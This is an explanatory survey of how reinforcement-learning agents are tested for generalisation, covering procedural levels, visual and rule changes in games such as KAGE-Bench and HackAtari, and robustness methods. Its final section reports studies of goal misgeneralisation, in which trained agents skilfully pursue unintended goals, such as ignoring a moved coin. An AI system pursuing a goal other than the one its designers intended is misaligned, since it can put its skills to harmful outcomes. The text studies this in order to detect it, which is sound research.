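Procgen uses the same pool of artwork for its training and test levels. *Obstacle Tower* (Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) keeps some of its artwork, as well as some levels, out of training. The player climbs a 3D tower floor by floor, finding keys, pushing blocks and avoiding enemies. The seed sets the floor plans, room contents and lighting. A separate setting chooses one of several visual themes, each with its own textures and shapes.

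Agents trained on either one tower or 100, in the Ancient and Moorish themes. The researchers then tested them on five new towers, first in the familiar themes and then in a new theme, Industrial. For comparison, fifteen employees of Unity, the company behind the game, played after five minutes of practice. The table gives the average number of floors completed.

| Test | People | Rainbow, trained on 1 tower | Rainbow, trained on 100 towers |
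|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed tower | 15.2 | 7.0 | 4.8 |
| New towers, familiar themes | 15.6 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| New towers, new theme | 9.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Training on 100 towers helped with new floor plans but hardly at all with the new theme. People completed 40 per cent fewer floors with the new theme, while the better Rainbow agent completed 76 per cent fewer. PPO, trained on the same 100 towers, fell only from 0.8 floors to 0.6, but it completed too few floors to begin with for the small drop to indicate robustness.

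These agents are from 2019 and had trained for only 20 million steps, so their scores are weak evidence about current methods. The test's design is more useful. Because both sets of towers were new to the agents, Juliani and colleagues could attribute most of the extra drop in score to the theme, although they could not separate the effect of its textures from that of its shapes.

### Crafter with more zombies and fewer trees

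Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game in which the player gathers wood and stone, makes tools, eats, sleeps and fights off zombies. Each episode has a new map, and the score combines the success rates of 22 achievements, giving extra weight to rare ones. *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game* (Stanić, Tang and colleagues, 2022) changed how many objects the maps contain. The easiest world has 764 trees, 100 cows and 3 zombies on average. The hardest has 52 trees, 6 cows and 60 zombies.

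A PPO agent trained in the easiest world scored 14.6 there and 3.0 in the hardest. The best agent, whose network divides the screen into patches and learns which ones to attend to, fell from 17.8 to 4.9. But the hardest world would be difficult for any agent, and the researchers trained none in it, so the drops could come from the unfamiliar numbers, the harder game, or both.

Results from the standard version of Crafter make it possible to roughly separate the effect of training in a different world from the effect of playing a harder game. PPO agents trained in the easiest world scored 13.1 there and 8.8 in the standard world, a drop of 4.3 points. Agents trained in the standard world scored about 10.3 in it, so only about 1.5 points of the drop came from training in the easiest world instead of the standard one. The rest came from the game being harder. The patch-based agent scored higher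 in the standard world after training in the easiest one (12.8) than after training in the standard one (about 11.3). Its score still fell by 5.8 points from the easiest world to the standard one, so it would appear to have generalised badly if judged by that drop alone.

In a related experiment, Stanić and colleagues gave trees, zombies and other common objects four appearances, and tested agents on maps that contained only the last three. The scores of PPO agents that had seen each of those three 16 per cent of the time in training did not fall. The scores of agents that had never seen them fell from 10.5 to 7.3, as did the scores of agents that had seen each 1 per cent of the time. An evaluator who counts an appearance as familiar because it occurred somewhere in training may overestimate how well the agent can handle it.

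### Does generation from seeds hinder progress?

Kirk and colleagues argue in their survey that benchmarks built purely on seeds are a poor basis for progress in generalisation. They point out that an experimenter using such a benchmark can choose how many levels an agent trains on, but little else. A new seed changes the layout, artwork and objects all at once, so when the agent fails, the experimenter cannot tell which change was responsible. A researcher who wants to fix one weakness also cannot measure it separately.

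In Heist, for example, an agent could fail a new level because it didn't recognise a key, or because it saw the key but couldn't plan a route through the maze. Scores on new Procgen seeds can't be used to separate the two causes. To investigate, Trumpp and colleagues had to modify the benchmark so that they could change the image resolution without changing the levels or rules. Sharper images raised the scores in Heist, which suggests that poor visibility was part of the problem.

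Seeds also make it hard to test recombination and extrapolation. To test whether an agent can handle a familiar enemy in an unfamiliar kind of room, an experimenter must first check that the two never appeared together in training. With thousands of generated levels and no labels, the experimenter would have to inspect the levels or analyse the generator's code.

The first argument for procedural generation is that it can produce many levels. If an agent needs 10,000 levels to learn a general skill, making them by hand is impractical. According to Cobbe and colleagues, agents had already struggled to generalise from the few training levels in *Sonic the Hedgehog*, and progress was hard to measure.

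Random seeds also make the generalisation gap easier to interpret. When training and test levels come from the same distribution, the test levels are equally hard on average, so a large gap is evidence of overfitting. When experimenters changed the number of enemies in Crafter, much of the drop in performance came from the game being harder. Tests with controlled changes need an extra comparison, such as an agent trained in the test world, to rule out added difficulty as the cause.

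Kirk and colleagues accept much of this. In their survey, they say procedural generation is often the only good way to get a large variety of layouts, and they recommend testing on held-out seeds as the default for reinforcement learning in general. But they object to benchmarks that offer only random generation, and propose combining it with factors that the experimenter can set. They cite Obstacle Tower, which has separate control over visual themes, as one compromise.

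The building simulations by Taboga and colleagues are a more recent example. Their generator produces thousands of random buildings, but experimenters can also vary the climate and insulation while keeping the goal and controls fixed, or change the goal while keeping the building fixed. This addresses the main criticism and keeps the large supply of levels, so a new benchmark has little reason to let experimenters set only a seed and not the parameters themselves.

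### Habits that every generated level rewards

Testing on held-out seeds is a good way to expose an agent that has memorised particular levels, but it is much less useful for detecting a shortcut that the generator itself creates. Suppose the program behind the platform game always draws a cloud over the tile before each pit. The cloud agent would earn the full 30 points on every level, including millions it had never seen. Testing on more seeds would not reveal the shortcut, because the clouds would be in the right place on every level.

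In CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that has learned to reach the coin and one that has simply learned to run right can get the same score on unseen levels. A solution rate of 98 per cent is strong evidence that an agent can avoid obstacles like those in training, but it does not show which goal the agent has learned. Other researchers later moved the coin to distinguish between the two goals.

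As on fixed levels, the score does not count harm separately, so a CoinRun character earns nothing whether it runs into a saw or stands still until time runs out. If the researchers also counted deaths, they could use held-out levels to test whether an agent stays cautious in new layouts. But the count would still cover only the hazards that the generator can produce, and an agent that avoided every saw on 10,000 new levels might still walk into a hazard that looks different.

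Designers can widen the range of levels a generator can produce, as in Avalon, a benchmark that generates whole 3D worlds. But every new seed still produces a level within that range.

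## Tests that change the look or rules of a familiar game

Some researchers change one thing in a game that the agent already knows, such as the colour of the sky or the behaviour of an opponent, instead of generating a new random level. If the agent then fails, they know that the change caused the failure.

Two earlier benchmarks used visual changes of this kind in simulated control tasks. The Distracting Control Suite, from 2021, lets experimenters add a few kinds of visual distraction to standard tasks. RL-ViGen, from 2023, covers walking, handling objects, navigation and driving, and varies textures, lighting, camera angles, layouts and the robot's body. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing benchmarks either combine several changes at once or run too slowly to compare many changes systematically.

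### One platform game with 34 changes of appearance

KAGE-Bench uses a two-dimensional platform game in which a character runs to the right over ground of varying height. The agent sees a 128-by-128-pixel image and can combine the left, right and jump buttons. It earns 0.2 points for each unit of new ground. It loses 0.1 points on every time step, plus another 10 if it presses jump and another 5 if it doesn't move horizontally. An episode lasts 500 time steps, and the agent succeeds if it covers 490 units.

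The benchmark has 34 pairs of settings, each with one for training and one for testing. The two settings in a pair have the same rules and reward and differ in only one visual parameter. The pairs cover six factors: the background, the character's appearance, distracting figures, lighting effects, image filters such as brightness or noise, and the colour of the platforms. For each pair, Cherepanov and colleagues trained ten PPO agents from different random seeds, for 25 million time steps each. The agents see one frame at a time and have no memory. Without an agent, the game can run at up to 33 million time steps per second on one graphics processor. The 340 training runs took about 500 processor-hours.

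### A new look as a new policy

Cherepanov and colleagues prove that a purely visual shift has the same effect as replacing the agent's policy in an unchanged game. They show this by following a single time step of play.

1. The game turns its state s into a picture o. The probability of each picture, O(o | s), depends on the visual settings.
2. The agent chooses an action a from the picture alone, with probability π(a | o).
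3. The game moves to its next state, which depends on s and a but not on the picture.

The first two steps together give the probability of each action in each state:

π_v(a | s) = Σ π(a | o) × O_v(o | s), summed over all pictures o

where v stands for the visual settings. The picture can influence the game only through the action. An imaginary player who saw the state directly and followed π_v would therefore pass through the same states, and take the same actions, with the same probabilities. Its average return, distance and success rate would be the same too. When the settings change from v to w, the change in the agent's score equals the difference between π_v and π_w in one and the same game.

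In the small platform game, the cloud agent jumps at tiles 5 and 12 because clouds hang there. If the artist erases the clouds, the agent's network stays the same, but the agent walks right at both tiles instead of jumping. Its return falls from 30 to 5, the same return an agent would get by only pressing *right*.

When the look varies at random, how the formula applies depends on how often the game changes it. Suppose the game decides at random in each frame whether to show clouds, and shows them half the time. The cloud agent then jumps each pit with probability one half and reaches the flag in a quarter of episodes. If the game instead decides once per episode, the agent reaches the flag in half of episodes. The formula describes the first case, where clouds can come and go between frames. Where KAGE-Bench picks a background colour once per episode, the result applies to each colour separately,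 and the scores then have to be averaged.

In the Crafter experiments, a drop in score could come from harder rules. The theorem rules out that explanation here, but a filter could still hide something the agent needs. Strong noise or extreme brightness could make the ground hard for any player to see, and no agent in the filter pairs trained with the filter on. Shifting every hue by 180 degrees is a cleaner test because it recolours the scene but leaves the objects in place, and success still fell from 0.86 to 0.01.

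### Success rates for the six factors

The table gives the average success rate for each factor, along with the loss in distance covered.

| Factor | Pairs | Success, training look | Success, new look | Loss of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 12% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 21% |
| Platform colour | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 4% |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 30% |
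| Distracting figures | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 4% |
| Character's appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 2% |

Results differ widely between pairs within some of these averages. Success stayed at 0.80 when the researchers added 27 kinds of walking figures to the scene, but fell from 0.75 to 0.06 when they added seven shapes that looked the same as the agent's character. A plausible reason is that the agent could no longer tell which shape it controlled.

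Success on the new background averaged 0.42 across the ten pairs, but the results split into two groups. In five pairs, the agents trained on plain black, and their success fell from at least 0.90 to at most 0.07. In the other five, they trained on colours or pictures, and their success on the new background was between 0.65 and 0.98.

Agents trained on black and tested on 128 pictures went from 0.90 to 0.06. Agents trained on three pictures and tested on another one went from 0.77 to 0.78. It is tempting to credit the variety of the training pictures, but agents trained on a single picture did nearly as well, going from 0.94 to 0.85 on a different one. Most of the benefit therefore came from having any picture at all. Against plain black, an agent can treat everything that isn't black as part of the game, and the first photograph breaks that rule. Two more pictures then removed the remaining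 drop, both in this version and in one with a skeleton as the character. (The comparison with black is also uneven, since one test used 128 pictures and the other used one.)

### How far to trust the success rates

The threshold for success is strict. The character moves about one unit per time step, so an agent that has to cover 490 units in 500 time steps can waste only about ten of them. When Cherepanov and colleagues removed all colour from the picture, success fell from 1.00 to 0.02, but the distance fell only from 499 units to 436, so the agents still made steady progress but were too slow to pass. A background of random noise did much more damage, reducing the distance from 456 units to 124. The researchers say they did not tune the threshold to exaggerate the gaps, but readers need the distance figures to tell these two cases apart.

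A policy that ignores the screen and always presses right and jump together succeeds in 59 per cent of episodes. Agents with a changed character succeed in 60 per cent, and agents behind a filter succeed far less often than the blind policy. But the blind policy incurs the 10-point penalty on all 500 time steps, for a return of about −5,000, while the agents with a changed character average −409 because they still choose when to jump. Cherepanov and colleagues therefore recommend reading success together with return.

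The published figures are also maxima. The researchers tested each agent at regular checkpoints during training, about five times per run, and kept the best value of each measure. An agent that succeeded in 20, 80, 30, 50 and 40 per cent of test episodes would enter the average as 0.80, although its mean is 0.44. The best results in training and on the new look can even come from different checkpoints. The researchers chose this method to see whether an agent could close the gap between the two at any point in training. It makes the low scores more convincing, since the agents reached only 0.11 at their best, but the high scores may overstate how well an agent would do if someone had to choose one checkpoint without seeing the test results.

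Ten seeds are few for comparing factors. All nine filter pairs share the same unfiltered training condition, yet average success in training ranges from 0.60 to 1.00. The published standard errors are consistent with most runs either mastering the game or failing completely. For example, six successful runs out of ten would give 0.60 with a standard error of 0.16, as reported. The collapse under filters is much too large to come from variation between seeds, but new seeds could easily change the order of factors with similar drops.

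The order also depends on how the researchers picked the pairs. They tried many visual changes on the same kind of PPO agent, then selected a range from mild to severe. They caution that the order is not universal, and a different agent might fail on different pairs.

### Editing the memory of Atari games

KAGE-Bench does not change the rules. Changing the rules of an old Atari game is harder because its source code is not public. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) instead modifies games by overwriting the console's memory while they run. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars. Setting them all to zero turns every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control how the cars move, and setting them all to the same number makes the cars drive in columns.

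In *Pong*, cells 21 and 50 both contain the height of the opponent's paddle. Changing cell 21 moves the paddle, but changing cell 50 has no effect because the game overwrites it at the next time step. The researchers used cell 21 to make a "lazy" opponent that stands still after hitting the ball and moves again once the agent has returned it.

Freezing the opponent in *Pong* while the ball travels toward the agent tests the shortcut that Blüml and colleagues describe. The usual opponent follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's. An agent that watches the ball should play just as well when the opponent freezes. *Pong* scores run from −21 to 21, and with this change a PPO agent trained on the normal game fell from 18 to −15, while DQN fell from 19 to −15. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the agents would not have revealed the problem, because they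 highlight the ball and both paddles.

To check whether the lazy opponent makes the game harder in some way that people don't notice, Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on the altered game from the start. These agents scored 18.1 there, against 16.0 for agents trained and tested on the normal game. PPO can learn the altered version well, so the drop came from what agents trained on the normal game had learned there.

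### Why easier games make a better test

Blüml and colleagues concentrated on changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged, to rule out added difficulty as the cause of a failure. They stopped the cars in *Freeway*, held the ice floes still in *Frostbite*, and removed the monkeys and falling coconuts from *Kangaroo*. A player who had learned the intended skill should do at least as well as before. By 2025, their collection had grown to more than 200 variations of 33 games.

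To check that the changes were easy, Blüml and colleagues asked people to play. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played its single variation for 15. The researchers give the number of participants as 128 in most places and 134 in one, which they don't explain. Their detailed account supports 128. Of the 160 people who took part to the end, they excluded those who had stopped playing actively, had technical trouble or had not finished every phase. Either way, only about nine people played each game.

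People improved in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in *BankHeist*, where the variation adds police cars that chase the player, and clearly worse in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where it changes the maze. The agents mostly got worse. Even IMPALA, which held up best among the agents that play from pixels, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. The table shows some of the results before and after the change.

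| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong*, lazy opponent | −15.2 → −12.2 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| *Freeway*, cars stand still | 17.7 → 35.8 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| *Breakout*, paddle and ball red | 8.4 → 10.3 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| *Frostbite*, ice floes stand still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| *Kangaroo*, no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
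| *Ms. Pac-Man*, different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
| *Space Invaders*, shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

Small changes could sharply lower an agent's score. Moving the shields in *Space Invaders* by three pixels cut DQN's score from 4,173 points to 475, though the researchers note that human players often don't notice such a shift. The effect also depended on which object changed. PPO played *Breakout* as well as before when all the blocks were red, but could hardly play when the paddle and ball were red.

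IMPALA averaged more than the professional human reference across the variations despite its ten large losses, partly because of a few very high scores. In one variation of *Asterix*, its score rose from 3,543 to 240,218, but the score from random play also rose, from 219 to 2,063, so points had become easier to get.

### Weak points in the comparison with people

Unlike the agents, the people could learn during the test. They had 15 minutes to get used to each variation, which they always played last, after at least 25 minutes of the original. Their scores show that people can manage the variations if they keep learning. The scores are weaker evidence of how people play in the first few seconds after a change, which would be the fair comparison with a zero-shot agent. The participants were also far from expert. In *Pong* they lost badly in both versions, and the uncertainty ranges for their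 two scores overlap.

Removing the dangers from a game makes it easier for a person but can make it harder for a program that learns from reward. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents directly on *Kangaroo* without its dangers and on *Donkey Kong* without barrels, and the agents scored 0 in both. In the normal *Kangaroo*, an agent earns points by punching monkeys. Without the monkeys, it has to climb a long way to the young kangaroo before it earns much. A score of 0 in this variation is therefore weak evidence that an agent trained on the normal game relied on shortcuts. The agent may have been pursuing the monkeys all along, which would be a case of goal misgeneralisation.

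Other variations pass this check. PPO agents trained on the normal *Ms. Pac-Man* scored 2,312 in that version and 456 in one with a different maze, while agents trained in the different maze scored 2,228 in it. In *Boxing* with one arm disabled, agents trained with both arms scored 1.9, and agents trained with one arm scored 82.2. These agents trained for only 10 million frames, compared with 200 million in the 2025 study, so their scores are lower than those in the table. Results like these are the strongest evidence in the HackAtari work because they show that the same algorithm can play the altered game well.

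The collection may also become less useful as more developers use it. Blüml and colleagues warn that developers could fit their agents to its particular variations. An agent trained on lazy opponents and red paddles may do well on both and still fail on the next change. The variations would then no longer test agents on changes that their trainers had not listed in advance.

### Agents that see objects instead of pixels

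Blüml and colleagues tested several agents that receive either a description of the objects on the screen, with their types, positions and sizes, or a simplified picture that shows only the objects. When they turned the player's figure in *Boxing* red, the ordinary PPO agent's score fell from 99 to −1, while every object-based agent kept at least 85 per cent of its score.

These agents resist a change of colour because colour hardly affects the input to their policy. A red boxer and a white boxer in the same place produce the same description, so the agent takes the same action. In the terms of the KAGE-Bench theorem, π_v stays the same when v changes. This depends on detecting the objects correctly whatever their colour. The HackAtari tools can read positions directly from the console's memory, so recolouring doesn't affect them. A robot would have to recognise objects by camera, and a new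 colour could again cause errors.

When the rules change instead of the look, the description of the objects remains correct, but the action that used to follow from it may now be wrong. When the ice floes in *Frostbite* were held still, every object-based agent lost about 90 per cent or more of its score. An agent that jumps when a floe is about to arrive gets no cue to jump if the floe never moves. A list of objects also doesn't remove every shortcut. In *Pong*, the list includes the height of the opponent's paddle, which predicts the ball's position as well as it did on the screen.

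The most robust agents of this kind choose their actions with decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about the objects. They lost less than 30 per cent in 9 of the 15 games. They did much better than the pixel agents did, but people improved in most of the same games.

### Methods for visual robustness

The oldest remedy is to distort the training pictures. Cherepanov and colleagues tried this on eight of their hardest pairs by covering random parts of each picture with coloured rectangles. All the agents mastered the training game, and their success on the new look rose in seven of the eight pairs. Success rose from 0.04 to 0.23 with four added lights and from 0.06 to 0.34 with seven lookalike shapes. It reached only 0.03 after a full hue shift, and it fell from 0.32 to 0.04 with red platforms.

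Four other methods failed to learn even the training game. The researchers suspect this was because these methods crop and shift the pictures, while an agent needs to know where the character and the next obstacle are to time a jump. Distortions that are harmless in some tasks can remove vital information in others.

Two methods from autumn 2026 work instead on the agent's internal representation, the list of numbers into which its network compresses each picture. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) addresses agents that plan ahead with a learned model. Such an agent predicts how an action will change the list, then predicts the next change from that prediction, and so on. An unfamiliar background distorts the first list, and the error can grow with each step.

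VIGOR shifts all its training pictures slightly and blends unrelated images into half of them. It then penalises the model when its predictions from the blended pictures differ from the lists for the unblended pictures that follow. A second penalty keeps the lists for the blended and unblended versions of each picture close together. On two robot-arm tasks, removing the first penalty cut the average score to 46 per cent of the full method's, while removing the second cut it to 88 per cent.

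Park and colleagues trained agents on undisturbed pictures of six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which simulates simple moving bodies, and four from Robosuite, which simulates robot arms. They tested the agents with ten seeds on the seven kinds of visual distraction in RL-ViGen's procedure. The table compares VIGOR with TD-MPC2, the planning agent it builds on, and with the best rival, a method that removes random spatial frequencies from training pictures.

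| Average return with distractions | TD-MPC2 | Best rival | VIGOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control Suite | 599.1 | 752.0 | 777.6 |
| Robosuite | 40.2 | 91.8 | 131.8 |

Returns in the DeepMind Control Suite cannot exceed 1,000, so TD-MPC2 can have lost at most 401 points to the distractions. If the two agents are equally good without distractions, VIGOR's gain of 178.5 points over TD-MPC2 makes up at least 44 per cent of that loss. VIGOR's advantage over the best rival is only 3.4 per cent. On Robosuite the advantage is 44 per cent, but the best rival's return is low there, and much of the problem remains. On the two robot-arm tasks that the researchers broke down by difficulty, VIGOR's return fell from 332 with easy distractions to 146 with extreme ones.

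Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, first measured how a visual shift changes the list of numbers. They found the directions in which the lists vary most during training, then changed the background, added lookalike figures or altered the character. In each case the lists moved mainly along those directions, but by unfamiliar amounts. The ten most important directions accounted for 85 to 96 per cent of the squared length of the shift in the average list.

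Their method adds random noise along those same directions during training, so that the part of the network that chooses actions gets used to such movements:

new list = z + Σ pᵢ × σᵢ × εᵢ × vᵢ, summed over the main directions

Here z is the original list, vᵢ is one direction, σᵢ is the usual spread of the lists along it, εᵢ is a random number, and pᵢ sets the strength of the noise. The best strength was around 0.9, which made the noise almost as large as the usual spread. Noise of equal size in all directions made the agents perform worse than no noise did.

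On the team's own platform game, the method raised PPO's best average return under visual shifts by up to 20 per cent. It also beat plain PPO at the end of training in all five Procgen games tested. Other methods matched or beat it in some of these games, and one was clearly better in Heist. The Procgen results are harder to interpret as visual robustness because new levels also change the layout. Zelezetsky and colleagues also report the best noise strength and schedule for each game, but a user facing an unknown change could not choose the settings that way. In RL-ViGen's door-opening task, the method reached a reward of about 20 after 520,000 time steps, compared with 13 for the same algorithm without it. It also helped in a lifting task.

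Neither team's main experiments used KAGE-Bench, so their gains cannot be matched to its six factors. VIGOR's agents still struggle when the camera rotates, because their training prepares them for changes in appearance but not in viewpoint. The noise method helps less when Zelezetsky and colleagues invert all the colours, or change the background, the distracting figures and the character at once. These images shift the lists in directions that hardly varied in training, where the added noise gave the agent no practice.

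## Tests that tell a lost skill from a wrong goal

A low score alone does not show whether an agent in an altered game has lost its skill or is skilfully pursuing the wrong goal. The second failure is called goal misgeneralisation, and *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of it.

An agent trained on CoinRun can lose its skill or pursue the wrong goal. When Langosco and colleagues changed the image contrast, the agent could no longer play capably. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged monsters and cleared obstacles, but it often ran past the coin.

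"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" argues that a wrong goal might be more dangerous than a lost skill, because a capable agent can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. A hospital robot that no longer recognises doors gets stuck in a corridor, where somebody soon notices it. A robot that delivers medicine to the wrong ward can do harm on every trip. A clumsy robot can hurt people too, but better skills would make it safer, while the same improvement could make a robot with the wrong goal more harmful.

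### CoinRun with the coin moved

Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 standard CoinRun levels, with the coin always at the far right. They then put the coin at random reachable places in the test levels. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

The success rate can hide this, because an agent running right often bumps into the coin. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A script that only moves and jumps to the right collected it in 55.50 per cent, and the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in view behind the agent.

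Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. They counted a failure of skill if an agent died or got stuck, and goal misgeneralisation if it missed the coin but reached the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels made goal misgeneralisation much rarer, and doing so in more levels reduced it further.

A reader commenting on an earlier online account, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* by jbkjr and Langosco (2021), put the drop at about threefold when 2 per cent of the coins were random. The reader also noticed that failures of skill became more common as the share of random coins rose, and suggested that these agents may have learned that running right was not enough but were not yet good at anything more complicated.

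### What the value network had learned

PPO trains a policy and a *critic*, or value network, which estimates future reward. The critic guides the policy's training, so an evaluator might hope to infer the agent's goal from it.

Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

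The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply going right, so the researchers made the wall passable to find out. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an evaluator who relied on it would have expected the agent to stop there. Although the reward had been for the coin, the critic had learned to value the wall and the policy had learned to go right.

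### Cheese, coloured lines and keys

In another experiment, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese to random places, the mouse still ran to the corner. They then trained it with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner, and enlarged the region step by step. Test performance improved, but the mouse kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. When the cheese is near the corner, running to the cheese and running to the corner are almost the same, which may be why this worked less readily than putting a few coins in random places.

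A second maze experiment tested whether the agent followed colour or shape. The agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 runs, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem.

In the third game, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, but the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the corner of the screen.

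### A recipe, with a red key

In all these experiments, the tester finds two goals that earn the same or nearly the same reward in training, builds scenes where the goals require different actions, and records progress towards each separately.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal criterion for choosing the scenes. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the unintended goal falls more than a chosen amount C short of the best possible return for the intended goal. In a *non-distinguishing* level, every optimal policy for the unintended goal is also optimal for the intended one, so the rewards there cannot discourage an agent from pursuing the unintended goal optimally.

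Suppose a designer wants an agent that fetches keys. Each training maze contains one red key, worth ten points, and nothing else to collect, so "go to the key" and "go to the red object" produce the same behaviour. Each test maze contains a blue key and a red ball, and ends when the agent takes either one. The table shows invented results for three agents in 100 test mazes.

| Agent | Takes key | Takes ball | Takes neither | Reaches an object | Key's share of objects taken |
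|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows shape | 88 | 10 | 2 | 98% | 90% |
| Follows colour | 10 | 88 | 2 | 98% | 10% |
| Has lost its skill | 10 | 10 | 80 | 20% | 50% |

If only keys earn points, the colour agent and the unskilled agent both average one point per maze. The fifth column separates them by skill, and the last column shows which object each agent favours when it reaches one.

The tester also needs control scenes. New mazes with only a red key show whether the agent can cope with an unfamiliar layout. Mazes with only a blue key show whether it can find blue keys, since an agent that cannot detect blue objects would seem to prefer red ones. An agent may also step on one object on its way to the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this by making one object invisible. Their agent still stepped on it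 about 20 per cent of the time, so they treated an 80 per cent preference as complete.

This method works only if the tester already suspects both goals. Langosco and colleagues also proposed a more general statistical test, which compares how probable an agent's path is for something pursuing a goal and for something following fixed reactions. They tried it on paths they had constructed in a small grid world. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route.

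The calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments. Their definition of goal misgeneralisation also requires a low test reward, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that it does not formally specify how low. A tester therefore has to set a threshold in advance.

### Colour, shape and chance

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the agent in the yellow-line experiment often could not see the line. The game shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent receives it, which made the lines disappear about half the time but the gems only about a fifth of the time. This may be part of why the agent chose the gem.

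They built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the original finding held up. But when the researchers made the line green, many agents chose it.

The likely explanation is that the agents receive each picture as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either of those channels. The researchers suspected that agents using the green channel preferred the green line, and those using the red channel preferred the gem. In a further test on black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a green line and a red one accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. Much of what looked like a preference for colour over shape therefore came from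 an arbitrary choice of channel, which could change with the random seed.

Some agents behaved in ways that a small sample would miss. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. An evaluator who tests a single trained agent learns much more about that agent than about what the same training would produce next time.

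Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. The researchers tested every agent on all 276 pairs that they could make from 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. They gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the choice as

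probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

An object that scores 2 higher than another has an 88 per cent probability of being chosen over it. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. The agents' choices were therefore fairly consistent, although their training had never rewarded them for choosing between two objects.

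Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. Brown and Young built a model of how each stage changes the value of each colour and shape. They fitted it to agents with one training stage, and it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. An evaluator who knows an agent's full training history could use such a model to decide which pairs of goals to test first.

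These results do not settle whether agents generally favour colour or shape. The two teams used different objects, colours and image sizes, and Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed.

### Did the reward ever single out the coin?

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes CoinRun's goal as correctly specified, because the agent receives a reward if and only if it collects the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) likewise says that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the designer's specification is correct.

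The opposing argument is that the training rewards fitted "reach the end of the level" just as well. Langosco and colleagues accept this, and say that training left the link between states and rewards underspecified, so an agent is bound to misgeneralise unless its learning algorithm happens to favour the intended goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this *goal-environment ambiguity* and proves that training under it may produce an agent that pursues a different goal in new situations.

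The disagreement is partly about what counts as the specification. CoinRun's reward function is code that specifies the reward for a coin in the middle of a level, but the agent receives only the rewards that the code produced in training. The yellow-line maze is more ambiguous, because a reward for reaching a yellow line does not determine whether the agent should go to a red line or a yellow gem when there is no yellow line. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the agent's choice a misgeneralisation only if the designer wanted it to seek lines.

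The online essay *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* argues that the word "misgeneralization" wrongly suggests an agent that had the right concept and extended it badly. For example, primates that invented condoms were not misapplying a concept of genetic fitness, because they had never been pursuing one. Steven Byrnes replied that "mis" only means wrong by the programmer's intention, as when a programmer says that software did the wrong thing. Another commenter still thought the word implied a naturally correct way to generalise, and suggested "malgeneralization".

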